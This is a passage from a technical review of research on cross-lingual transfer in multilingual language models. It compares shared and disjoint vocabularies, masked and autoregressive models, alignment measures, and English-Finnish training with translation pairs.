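In the experiments so far, each copy contained the same sentences as the original. To find out how much this helped, Deshpande and colleagues kept the new script but changed where the copy's text came from. In one version, the original and the copy came from different parts of the same Wikipedia. In the other, the original came from Wikipedia and the copy from web pages in Common Crawl.

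| Training text | XNLI | Names | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Different sentences, same source | −1.8 | −4.9 | −0.7 |
| Different sources | −5.9 | −22.0 | −4.2 |

Using different sentences from the same source reduced transfer only slightly. A similar split did much more harm in the miniature, but Deshpande and colleagues used hundreds of times as much text. The measures also differ, and transfer can persist despite a considerable loss of alignment.

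Changing the source lowered scores much more, by up to 17 points on names. The original and the copy have exactly the same grammar, so the loss must come from what the texts are about or how people wrote them, not from differences between languages. This is some of the best evidence that comparable text matters, because an experimenter can't hold grammar fixed with real languages.

As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, test data from Wikipedia may have exaggerated the loss on names. But the direct-training score here comes from the same bilingual model, so at least some of this effect cancels out. Fine-tuning on the copy could still teach that model some Wikipedia vocabulary that it wouldn't learn from the original.

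The effect varied widely between languages. When the two texts came from different sources, transfer on names fell short by 34.7 points in Arabic and 30.3 in French, but 14.3 in English and 8.6 in Hindi. On XNLI, French lost 10.9 points and Hindi only 0.5. Any web sample differs from Wikipedia in subject and style, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. A model might transfer badly because the two texts describe different parts of the world, or because encyclopedia articles and shop pages describe the same things in different ways.

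### How well matching tokens predict transfer

Deshpande and colleagues also calculated an alignment score, the percentage of tokens whose nearest embedding in the copy was that of their counterpart. Dufter and Schütze's word-translation test used a similar measure.

They calculated the score for six English copies, all with new tokens.

| English copy | Tokens matched | XNLI loss | Tagging loss |
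|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences | 90.0% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| French order | 57.3% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Different sentences, same source | 43.0% | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Different sources | 11.8% | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Reversed | 0.16% | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| Shuffled | 0.01% | 27.7 | 59.0 |

They then compared the two rankings, by alignment and by transfer, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a copy's positions in the two rankings, and n is the number of copies, the correlation is

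ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation equals 1 when the rankings agree completely. Deshpande and colleagues report 0.94 for XNLI, 0.93 for names and 0.89 for tagging. For six copies, the formula gives 0.94 when just one neighbouring pair is out of order: 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35).

These correlations are high, but they come from only six English copies, and two of those account for most of the variation. The other four all lose less than 6 points on XNLI, although their alignment ranges from 12% to 90%. The copy from a different source has much worse alignment than the one with French word order, yet does slightly better on tagging.

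Transfer and token alignment could also fall together without either affecting the other. Reversing the order makes tokens harder to match, and it may separately reduce transfer by preventing the higher layers from using context in the same way for both versions. Some transfer is evidently possible without this kind of alignment, since the reversed copy still scored 55.7% on XNLI, far above chance, even though the model had matched almost none of its tokens.

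A similar pattern appears in real languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested language models on a task in one language after giving them examples in another language in the prompt. Internal alignment predicted success better than linguistic similarity did. But this is also a correlation, and the amount or quality of training text could affect both alignment and success.

To test for a causal effect, researchers need to change alignment directly. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) did this with XLM-R, a multilingual masked model, in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained it further on translated sentences in four language pairs, with objectives that pulled together matching sentences, matching tokens or both. They then fine-tuned it on English and tested it in nine other languages. When they fine-tuned the whole model, average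 accuracy changed by −3 to +4 points on tagging and by −4 to +1 points on classifying sentences by topic.

Results varied more when they froze the model and trained only a final classifier. Pulling matching sentences together raised topic accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while pulling only tokens together lowered it by 6 to 20. However, the token objective also failed to bring representations closer in the middle layer where the other objectives usually did. Tagging improved most when they continued ordinary masked training on the same sentences, without any alignment objective.

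Veitsman and colleagues suggest that alignment and the tasks often call for unrelated changes to the model. Let g be the gradient for alignment, the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the alignment error, and h the gradient for the task. A small step of size η that improves alignment changes the task error by about

−η g · h.

When the two directions are at right angles, g · h is zero and improving alignment has almost no immediate effect on the task. For tagging, the directions were often nearly at right angles.

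XLM-R already aligned sentences well, and most of the increases in their similarity were below .02. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more alignment doesn't reliably help an already well-aligned model, but it provides little evidence about a model that can't match any tokens.

*mOthello* reports a much larger change in alignment. Adding four shared tokens to a pair of Othello-based languages raised accuracy on a cross-language alignment test from about 50% to 97%. Yet even with eight shared tokens, fine-tuning on one language didn't improve the model's predictions in the other. Transfer appeared only when the models gave their answers in a common set of tokens. XNLI's three possible answers are already the same in every language, so alignment may be more useful there than in Othello.

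### From copies to real languages

An altered copy is far more like its original than most real languages are like each other. The English copy with new tokens and French word order scored 91.5 on tagging by transfer. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) took taggers trained on 70 languages and tested them on 153. Accuracy averaged 93.4% within a language but 43.0% between languages. The two results aren't directly comparable, since many of the 153 languages were missing from multilingual BERT's training text and the taggers also used features learned from one language alone. But the large gap suggests that script and French word order account for only a small part of what makes real transfer difficult.

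Blaschke and colleagues found that similar syntax best predicted transfer for tagging and parsing. For classifying topics from character sequences, the best predictor was overlap in three-character sequences. They cite a review that advises researchers to use natural languages instead of artificial ones. But different kinds of similarity between natural languages are hard to separate. In their data, for example, vocabulary similarity and family relatedness had a correlation of 0.87.

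Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, compared how the model represents grammatical relations in 24 real languages. They represented each relation, such as that between a verb and its object, by subtracting one word's representation from the other's. The more two languages differed on this measure, the more accuracy a parser lost when transferred from one to the other. Of 116 grammatical features, those concerning word order were the most important for predicting these differences. This suggests that realistic differences in word order do matter for parsing, though relatedness could again explain part of the pattern.

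Artificial languages may also mislead researchers about training. Deshpande and colleagues gave each copy as much text as its original. Schäfer and colleagues trained GPT-style models on two copies of English and found that the copies hardly helped each other when they had equal shares of the text. When one copy had 90% of the text, the other benefited a great deal. For English and French, they couldn't establish whether an unequal split had the same effect.

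In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) tested how well an English model adapts to altered English. On MNLI, the English counterpart of XNLI, the model scored 88% with normal text, 85% after fine-tuning on reversed text and 86% with French or Japanese word order. When they shuffled the embeddings so that each token had another token's, it scored 34%, and further training on 15 million tokens raised this only to 72%. The model relearned word order much more easily than word identity. But it had labelled examples in the altered English, so the results don't measure how well it transfers without them.

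As a compromise, Chai and colleagues altered English and paired it with unaltered real languages, using disjoint vocabularies. Moving English verbs after their objects barely changed XNLI scores, but the effect was clearer when the models had to find a sentence's translation. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points for Hindi and 5.6 for Turkish, which both put the verb after the object. It fell by 4.1 to 7.3 points for Spanish, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, which put the verb before the object. All six changes are in the direction expected if matching word order helps alignment. Chai and colleagues caution that retrieval scores are unstable without fine-tuning, and other changes of order gave less regular results. Still, even without shared tokens, a realistic difference in word order lowered alignment by only a few points and barely affected transfer on XNLI, a far smaller reduction than reversal caused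 in the English copies.

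## GPT-style models that fail without shared tokens

K and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Deshpande and colleagues all worked with masked models. Most large language models today are autoregressive, and losing shared tokens can do far more damage to these models. Kallini and colleagues trained 24 small autoregressive models, one for each combination of six language pairs and four vocabularies. The pairs matched English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. Each model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters besides its embeddings, like the smallest GPT-2, and processed 6.6 billion tokens in training.

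### Changing only the numbers

Kallini and colleagues first split all the text into tokens with the token list of XLM-R, which has about 250,000 entries. After that they changed only the token numbers. Let N be the length of the list, and let O′ be the set of tokens that the two languages share in a given version. English tokens keep their numbers. In the other language, a token with number x becomes

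x′ = x if x is in O′, and x′ = x + N if it is not.

Suppose "actor", which is also a Spanish word, has token ID 900. If it belongs to O′, it keeps that ID in Spanish text, and both languages train the same embedding. If it doesn't, its ID in Spanish text is 250,900, which has its own embedding that starts from random values.

In the first version, O′ contains every token that occurs in both languages' text, and in the last it is empty. For the two versions in between, the researchers used XLM-R to compare how tokens common to both languages behave in English sentences and in sentences of the other language. They put the more similar half of these tokens in one set and the less similar half in the other. For example, "actor" means the same in English and Spanish, while "pie", which is Spanish for foot, is a false friend, a word that looks the same but means something else.

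Unlike with Fake-English, every word splits the same way in all four versions, and every token is as common in each language's text as before. But a shared "actor" token is trained on both languages' sentences, while two separate ones are each trained on half as many.

The full overlap is also broad, because a token counts as common if it appears even once in each language's text. In the Chinese pair, such tokens make up 71% of the running Chinese text, presumably because some of the English sentences contain Chinese. Emptying O′ therefore removes code-switching as well as anchors, since an English brand name in a Chinese sentence gets a new token ID.

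### The collapse of transfer

Kallini and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it on XNLI in the other language.

| XNLI accuracy in | All common tokens shared | Only tokens alike in meaning | Only tokens unlike in meaning | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
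| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, Spanish kept less than a quarter of its margin over guessing, compared with about 96% in K and colleagues' masked models. Most of the other languages scored close to chance. On a second task, finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, removing shared tokens lowered the F1 score from 52.8 to 7.5 in Spanish and from 26.1 to 2.7 in Chinese.

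The models without shared tokens scored between 75.7% and 78.1% on XNLI in English, about the same as the others, so they were not generally worse. These English scores also make it unlikely that the collapse came from losing the extra training that shared embeddings get, because the English embeddings lost it too.

Matching the subject matter did not produce transfer either. The training sentences came from CCMatrix, a collection of web sentences paired with their translations, and the researchers shuffled and interleaved the two languages. The English and Spanish text therefore described the same things in nearly the same proportions, a closer match than any two Wikipedias. If describing the same world were enough for transfer, it should have occurred easily here.

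Two details of the training text limit that conclusion. Shuffling probably put most sentences far from their translations, so the experiment doesn't show what adjacent translations would do. Shuffling also left the model little useful context beyond the current sentence, whereas K and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues found that BERT uses distant words to match languages, so the lack of connected text may have made alignment harder, but Kallini and colleagues didn't test this.

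Sharing tokens could also have helped during fine-tuning rather than the original training. With full overlap, 99.8% of the running tokens in the Spanish test also occur in the English text, so fine-tuning on English can adjust many of their embeddings directly. But when the languages share only tokens with similar meanings in both, the figure falls to 18% and Spanish accuracy is almost the same, so the amount of direct overlap with the test evidently matters little in Spanish.

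Meaning mattered more in Arabic. Tokens with similar meanings make up about 10% of the running Arabic text, and tokens with different meanings about 8%. Sharing only the first set gave 61.1%, as good as sharing all tokens, while sharing only the second gave 49.4%. Kallini and colleagues note that the helpful tokens in Chinese and Arabic are often English words that writers have mixed into their sentences. This makes it hard to separate the effect of shared tokens from that of code-switching.

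### Tokens that shared only a number

Before fine-tuning, Kallini and colleagues measured how similar the middle layer's representations of a token were in the two languages. They compared the 500 common tokens most alike in meaning with the 500 least alike. If m₁ and m₂ are the average similarities of the two groups and s is the typical spread within a group, the effect size is

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s.

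A positive d means that tokens with the same meaning have more similar representations, as one would hope.

| Language paired with English | All common tokens shared | Only tokens alike in meaning | Only tokens unlike in meaning | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| German | 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 1.8 | 3.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 1.4 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
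| Arabic | 1.3 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Swahili | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 0.7 |

The negative values are perhaps the clearest artifact in the literature on shared features. In Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, when only tokens with different meanings shared an ID, the model represented those tokens as more alike than tokens with the same meaning. For example, the Turkish word "on" means ten, so neither facts about the world nor translations would lead a model to represent it like the English preposition "on". A researcher who looked only for similar representations in such a model would find many, but most would be between words with different meanings.

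Context can correct the error. Kallini and colleagues report that the false similarity was strongest early in training and had disappeared in Spanish and German by the end. They suggest that distant languages provide less context to correct for a misleading number.

The last column shows that some similarity of meaning survives with no shared tokens. An effect of 0.5 is small. If similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair with the same meaning would be more similar than a random pair with different meanings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For an effect of 1.0, the figure is 76%. The surviving similarity may partly reflect token frequency rather than meaning, because the less similar tokens tend to be much more common, and frequency can affect a token's representation.

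However, this test compares the two languages' representations directly, so it could miss layouts that are similar but rotated relative to each other, as Dufter and Schütze's score could. A simple check would be to fit a rotation between the two languages, as Zhou and colleagues did for separate models.

### More practice for the same word

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) examined what a shared embedding does for a word. They trained GPT-style models on about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch and the rest English. In different versions, the languages shared embeddings for all identically spelled words, only true friends such as "winter", only false friends such as "brand" (Dutch for fire), or neither kind. Names and punctuation were shared in every version, so the two vocabularies were never completely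 separate.

They measured surprisal, which for a word w is

−log₂ P(w | preceding words).

A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves. In "The residents dislike the winter", for example, the researchers compared the surprisal of "winter", which is spelled the same in Dutch, with that of "prison", which is not a Dutch word.

True and false friends were both easier to predict than comparable words, but only when they had one embedding for both languages. For example, training on the English word "brand" made the Dutch word "brand" easier to predict, although their meanings are unrelated. Once Škrjanec and colleagues accounted for how often each word occurred in both languages, neither true nor false friends had a statistically significant advantage. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from extra training on the word, not from a shared meaning.

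Measures based on prediction can mislead, because English text can help a bilingual model predict Dutch even if the model connects no Dutch meaning to an English one. Human readers don't show the same pattern. In the studies that supplied the test sentences, Dutch speakers reading English read true friends faster than other words, but when they read Dutch, false friends gave them no clear advantage.

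### Putting languages into one alphabet

Another way to create shared tokens is to transliterate, or rewrite one script in another. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, trained 16 masked models on four sets of eight languages, with each set written in four forms: the ordinary script, phonetic symbols, the Latin alphabet and a cipher. The cipher moved every letter of the Latin version along the alphabet by a different number of places in each language. With a shift of four, "apple" becomes "ettpi".

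The cipher keeps the shared letters but removes the shared words, so it separates two benefits of a shared alphabet. The first is that the model recognises the letters instead of replacing them with a marker for unknown text. The second is that words such as "Canada" are split into the same tokens in different languages.

Both benefits appeared in languages absent from the original training. Text in the Latin alphabet scored best in 11 of 12 comparisons, beating the cipher by about 1 to 2 points on XNLI. The cipher beat the ordinary script in most sets, mainly because it removed unknown characters. Scores also tended to be higher when a language shared longer pieces with one of the training languages, and lower when it shared many single letters. A shared piece like "ada" is more likely than a shared "a" to come from the same word in both languages.

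For languages in the original training, changing the script made no significant difference on XNLI. This is much weaker evidence than K and colleagues' similar finding that masked models work without shared tokens, because Jung and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples in the language they tested. Their scores therefore measure how well a model adapts to a language, not how well it transfers from another one.

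### Carrying a grammar rule into English

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an autoregressive model can learn a grammar rule in one language and use it in the next. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", although "donkey" is nearer. A sentence like "Dogs play the cello" can't teach a model this rule, because it also fits the simpler rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun.

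The researchers trained models on a first language and then on English text from which they had removed the sentences that would distinguish the two rules. Sentences that do distinguish them made up half of the first-language text in one version and none of it in a control version. If models trained on the first version score higher than the control models on English sentences like the one about the dogs, evidence from the first language must have carried over. The table shows that gain in percentage points on a test with 50,400 sentence pairs.

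| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

In the first row, the second language is also English. With no shared tokens, its tokens have new numbers, as in the renumbered Bible. The grammar is identical, yet most of the gain disappears. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a grammar rule carries over only if the languages share some vocabulary.

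The results support a weaker claim than that. When all tokens are shared, the English row involves no second language, only more training in English, so the 5.45 points measure how well the model retains a rule. The three real language pairs are the proper test, and for each of them the statistical analysis does not rule out that sharing tokens made no difference. The 1,000 shared tokens are also a larger link than they seem, because they make up about 60% of the running text in the English row.

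The way the models learned the second language is a bigger problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues froze all the layers after the first stage and trained only the embeddings. A model that shares all its tokens starts with mostly good embeddings, but a model that shares none has to learn every English embedding from scratch to fit layers it can't change. Even when the first stage contained no helpful evidence, the models with no shared tokens scored about 51.6% on the English test and those that shared everything scored 56.0%, where guessing would score 50%. The models with no shared tokens may have learned the renumbered English too poorly to show any rule, whether or not the layers still contained it.

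Artetxe and colleagues froze a masked model's layers in much the same way and got good transfer, so good transfer is possible with frozen layers. But they trained the new embeddings on a whole Wikipedia, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used 50 million tokens, repeated eight times. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran a version in which the layers kept learning, but their discussion of limitations leaves open whether shared vocabulary would still be needed with more flexible training.

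### An autoregressive model that did transfer

Autoregressive models can sometimes connect disjoint vocabularies, so a general inability to do so cannot explain the results of Kallini and colleagues. In *PreAlign*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-style model on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens of a renumbered copy, with no ordinary tokens in common and no translations. After fine-tuning on English, the model scored 79.8% on XNLI in English and 74.9% in the copy.

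Adding English also improved ordinary prediction in the copy. A model trained only on the copy's 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 47.2, which fell to 21.6 when English was added. Facts, however, barely carried over. Li and colleagues trained the model on invented facts in English, then tested whether it could pick the true statement from four in the copy. It was right 26.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 90.3% when they first trained the model to represent matching words alike and swapped in some words from the copy during training. So a model can carry over the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another without carrying over facts about particular people and places.

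The next table compares this result with others from models whose two languages shared no ordinary tokens.

| Experiment | Type of model | Tested in | That language's share of the training text | XNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Masked | Spanish | About half | 70.9 |
| K and colleagues | Masked | English, after fine-tuning on its copy | About half | 77.5 |
| Kallini and colleagues | Autoregressive | Spanish | About half | 42.7 |
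| Li and colleagues | Autoregressive | Renumbered English | 1% | 74.9 |

The two autoregressive experiments differ in important ways, because Li and colleagues used a copy instead of a real language and used very little of it.

### Explanations that researchers have tested

Schäfer and colleagues directly tested the effect of the balance between languages by training GPT-style models on English and a renumbered copy in different proportions. With equal shares, the embeddings of matching tokens had an average similarity of 0.02, hardly more than random pairs. With a 90/10 split, the average was 0.28. The similarity between the model updates that a sentence and its copy would each produce in training also rose, from 0.07 to 0.53, so learning from one version was much more likely to help with the other.

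This could explain why Li and colleagues' model succeeded. The copy had so little text that reusing what the model had learned from English may have been easier than learning the copy separately. But it doesn't explain the difference between the Spanish results, because K and colleagues' masked models had roughly equal amounts of each language and still transferred. Schäfer and colleagues also tested English and French, and found no consistent increase in similarity when one language dominated.

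They also found that longer training made interference between the languages worse. To measure it, they took the amount of text a single-language model would need to predict a language as well as the bilingual model did, and divided it by the amount of text in that language the bilingual model had. A value below 1 means that training on the other language made the bilingual model's predictions worse. For two copies with equal shares, the value fell from 0.89 to 0.73 with twice as much text and to 0.64 with three times as much. Kallini and colleagues found little change in their models without shared tokens between 20,000 and 100,000 training steps.

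Making the models larger didn't solve the problem either. Schäfer and colleagues tested models with 11 million to 303 million non-embedding parameters, and greater size mainly increased the benefit of an unequal split. Gaber and colleagues' much larger model also failed to carry facts between two copies. Crowding more copies into one model seems to help more than enlarging it, which agrees with Dufter and Schütze's idea about limited space. When Schäfer and colleagues trained one model on ten copies with equal shares, the measure rose to about 1.7, so the copies helped each other.

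Word order can't be the main reason, since the copies that failed have exactly the same word order as the original. Deshpande and colleagues found that masked models depend more on shared tokens when word order differs. But Spanish lost most of its transfer in Kallini and colleagues' models even though its word order is close to that of English.

### Hidden ties and the direction of prediction

BERT's mask token and random word replacements still link two languages that have no words in common. An ordinary autoregressive model has neither, so when the vocabularies are disjoint, nearly every input token belongs to only one language.

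A few shared tokens can have a large effect, even through a third language. In *mOthello*, when two languages had no tokens in common but each shared two tokens with a third, a classifier trained on one of the two still worked on the other with about 90% accuracy. Schäfer and colleagues likewise found that a small number of shared tokens clearly helped two copies of English.

If BERT's marker plays this role, it would explain why masked models don't need shared words. But masked models still transferred when Wu and colleagues gave the languages separate embeddings and output layers, so these ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dufter and Schütze removed the marker and the random replacements from a masked model. In the experiments described here, nobody added such a marker to an autoregressive model.

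Fine-tuning is another possible cause of the failure. When the vocabularies are disjoint, fine-tuning on English examples changes the layers and the English embeddings but leaves the Spanish embeddings as they were, so they may no longer fit the layers. Kallini and colleagues also chose the version of each model that did best in English, which need not be the best for Spanish. However, K and colleagues fine-tuned their whole model too, and it still transferred. The weak similarities in Kallini and colleagues' models were also present before fine-tuning. Freezing different parts of the same model during fine-tuning would show how much this matters.

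In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why models might represent languages separately when they don't share tokens. They trained tiny autoregressive models on facts such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin", written in two artificial languages. The languages shared names, cities and years, but no other words. Every model recalled facts with over 99% accuracy in the language it had seen them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

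Blum and colleagues argue that a model separates languages when a text's language is easy to identify and useful for prediction. In their data, some cities were more common in one language, so the language was a clue to the answer. When they added facts to make each answer equally common in both languages, recall across languages improved, even when no fact appeared in both.

Kallini and colleagues' text was already well matched in subject matter across languages, so the language of a sentence gave little information about its topic. But when the vocabularies are disjoint, the language always helps predict the next token. If half the text is Spanish, a model that ignored the language would have to divide its probability between "dog" and "perro", which would add about one bit per token to its loss. The language can also be identified from any single token. A model would therefore learn to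 distinguish the languages very early, perhaps before it learned what words such as "dog" and "perro" had in common.

The same pressure exists in masked models, though, and they still transfer, so the most obvious remaining difference is the direction of prediction. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) asserts that left-to-right prediction makes alignment harder, and the contrast between the two Spanish experiments fits that claim. But those experiments also differed in their text, tokenizer and handling of positions, and none of the studies discussed here trained a masked and an autoregressive model on the same sentences with the same disjoint vocabularies.

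## English-Finnish models trained with and without translation pairs

Kallini and colleagues removed shared tokens from autoregressive models but left translations scattered through the text. Leino and Tiedemann varied how often a sentence appeared next to its translation and kept the shared tokens. They trained four models from scratch on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translation pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. Each model had 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters. Finnish is unrelated to English and has a very different grammar, so it should be harder to align with English than French or German would be.

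### Pairs and chunks

English made up 80% of every model's text and Finnish 20%, counting both halves of the pairs. Almost all the pairs came from two collections of web sentences that programs had matched. The 65 million pairs contain about 4.5 billion tokens, so the 5% model's 10 billion tokens of paired text took a little more than two passes through them.

Leino and Tiedemann put each translation pair into one of 60 templates, some in English and some in Finnish. One template begins with an instruction to translate an English sentence and ends with the Finnish version. With only one template, a model might have learned the layout instead of the relation between the languages.

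The models trained on 2,048-token chunks of text, and attention can't reach from one chunk into another. Developers usually join short documents to fill a chunk, so a chunk might contain an English recipe followed by a Finnish news story. Leino and Tiedemann prevented this by keeping English web text, Finnish web text and translation pairs in separate chunks. Apart from any foreign text within a web page, the pairs were therefore the only place where a model could use one language to predict the other, and the 0% model had no pairs.

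### Pictures and angles

The simplest of their five measures is a picture. They averaged the token representations in each of 997 English sentences and their Finnish translations, then used principal component analysis to reduce each sentence's 2,048 numbers to two. This method finds the directions along which the sentences differ most. Let δ be the difference between the average English and average Finnish representations, and let W describe how sentences vary within a language. The variance along a direction u of length 1 is then

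uᵀWu + ¼ (u · δ)².

The two languages form separate clouds in the picture only if the second term is large. In the middle layers of all four models, the clouds overlapped heavily, so the gap between the languages was small compared with other differences between sentences. But the calculation doesn't depend on which sentence translates which. Shuffling the Finnish sentences would leave the picture unchanged, so it can't show that a sentence is close to its translation.

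Cosine similarity, which does compare translations, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Translations had high similarity throughout the middle layers, but so did random pairs of sentences. This happens when all the representations share a large component. Suppose each is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two sentences whose individual vectors are unrelated then have a similarity of 9/10, or 0.90. If their individual vectors have a similarity of 0.5, the similarity between the sentences rises only to 0.95.

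The gap between translations and random pairs is more informative, but even an untrained model with random parameters had a clear gap, though it couldn't have learned what any sentence means. Leino and Tiedemann suspect that this gap comes from shared tokens, such as names, which have the same embeddings in both languages. They treat the cosine results as unreliable.

### Correlation without common coordinates

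They got clearer results from canonical correlation analysis, which they applied to 20,000 pairs of translated news sentences. It looks for a direction in the English representations and a direction in the Finnish ones such that, across the pairs, positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with those before. A plain average of the correlations would count minor directions as much as important ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, therefore proposed the weighted average

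Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ,

where ρᵢ is the correlation for the i-th pair of directions and αᵢ is larger for directions that account for more of the original representation.

The score peaked near 0.7 in all four models, regardless of the amount of parallel text. A score of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because the method searches for correlations and will find some by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance similarity grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. If two sets of n representations are unrelated and vary in all d dimensions, the average squared correlation is d/(n − 1). Here that would be 2,048/19,999, or about 0.10, which means a typical correlation of 0.32. With the 997 sentences used for the picture, the method would find perfect correlations between any two such sets. Leino and Tiedemann also scored shuffled pairs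 and an untrained model. The trained models scored well above both, so chance doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that rotating or stretching either language's representations doesn't change the correlations. The measure is good at finding similar layouts, but it can't show that the two languages use common coordinates. The languages could even be in different networks, like the single-language models of Zhou and colleagues, which scored highly on a related measure, CKA. The score of 0.7 in the 0% model therefore shows only that similar layouts develop without translation pairs, as they do in separate models.

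Such measures can also miss similarity. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, trained a masked language model whose CKA score fell to almost zero in the upper half of the network. After fine-tuning on English, the model still scored 72% on French XNLI, matching two similar models. They recommend comparing each neuron's activity for a sentence with its activity for the translation. Neurons within one model are already matched, so this comparison would test for common coordinates.

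### Counting neurons

Following *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Leino and Tiedemann tested how well each neuron's average activity in a sentence predicts the sentence's language. To score a neuron for Finnish, they ranked the sentences from highest to lowest activity. At each Finnish sentence, they counted the sentences up to and including that one and took the share that were Finnish. The score is the average of these shares. If the order is Finnish, English, Finnish, English, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A perfect detector of Finnish scores 1, and an uninformative neuron scores about 0.5.

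A neuron counted as language-neutral if it scored at most 0.55 for both languages. Close to 60% of neurons met this standard in layers 14 and 15 of every model, compared with about 38% overall. The table gives the totals, out of 132,096 neurons in each model.

| Neurons | 0% pairs | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-neutral | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Finnish-specific (at least 0.9) | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
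| English-specific (at least 0.9) | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |

The 0% model had the most language-specific neurons, but the 2% model had fewer than the 5% model. At a stricter threshold of 0.99, the 0% model no longer had the most. Each column comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

A language-neutral neuron need not represent the same thing in both languages. One that responded to rivers in English and taxes in Finnish would count as neutral if it was equally active in the two sets of sentences. Language-specific neurons also don't necessarily mean less sharing. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) presents evidence that such neurons move representations between a space common to all languages and one specific to each, so a model might need more of them to write good Finnish from shared features. That would fit the training results. After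 an early fall, the number of language-specific neurons rose in all four models for the rest of training, which led Leino and Tiedemann themselves to question the measure. According to *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), altering or fine-tuning these neurons doesn't meaningfully improve performance across languages. The lower counts in the models with translation pairs are therefore weak evidence of greater sharing.

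### Continuing an English story in Finnish

The last measure tests whether a model can use what it represents. Leino and Tiedemann used translated sentences to find a direction from English to Finnish at each layer. They then had the models continue 200 English stories from their beginnings while pushing the representations in that direction. In one story, Kia dislikes mushrooms but loves a pasta sauce, and then learns that it is mostly mushrooms. The 1% model continued the story in Finnish, writing that Kia was completely shocked and had never eaten anything so good.

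A separate language model rated the continuations from 1 to 4 for fluency and for coherence with the story. All four models wrote highly fluent Finnish, with average scores between 3.68 and 3.71. For coherence, Leino and Tiedemann compared the steered continuations with unsteered ones the models wrote for the same stories in Finnish. At the end of training, steering lowered coherence by 0.58 points in the 0% model, 0.69 in the 1% model, 0.65 in the 2% model and 0.57 in the 5% model, so the model with no pairs did about as well as the one with the most.

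This is the study's best evidence for shared features, since a model with entirely separate representations of English and Finnish shouldn't be able to continue the plot. It is still imperfect, because a model can copy "Kia" without understanding the English, and using characters and objects from the story earns some credit in the ratings.

During the first 20,000 training steps, or about 42 billion tokens, the 5% model lost the least coherence and the 0% model the most. Leino and Tiedemann take this as a sign that pairs speed up sharing. But the 5% model, unlike the 0% model, had already been trained to produce Finnish after English in the same context. That training might have helped with this task even if both models shared features between the languages equally. This explanation is plausible because the correlation scores from the same period showed no advantage for pairs.

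### Translated sentences without their partners

Leino and Tiedemann conclude that parallel text provides no major benefit for alignment. However, their 0% model probably contained a lot of translated text. They took 5% of every model's training text from the translation collections to prevent differences in subject matter between models. They don't say how they presented this text to the 0% model, but since that model had no pairs, the sentences presumably went into the ordinary English and Finnish chunks. If the English and Finnish halves were included equally, about 5 billion of the model's 40 billion Finnish tokens, or one in eight, had an English translation somewhere in the corpus.

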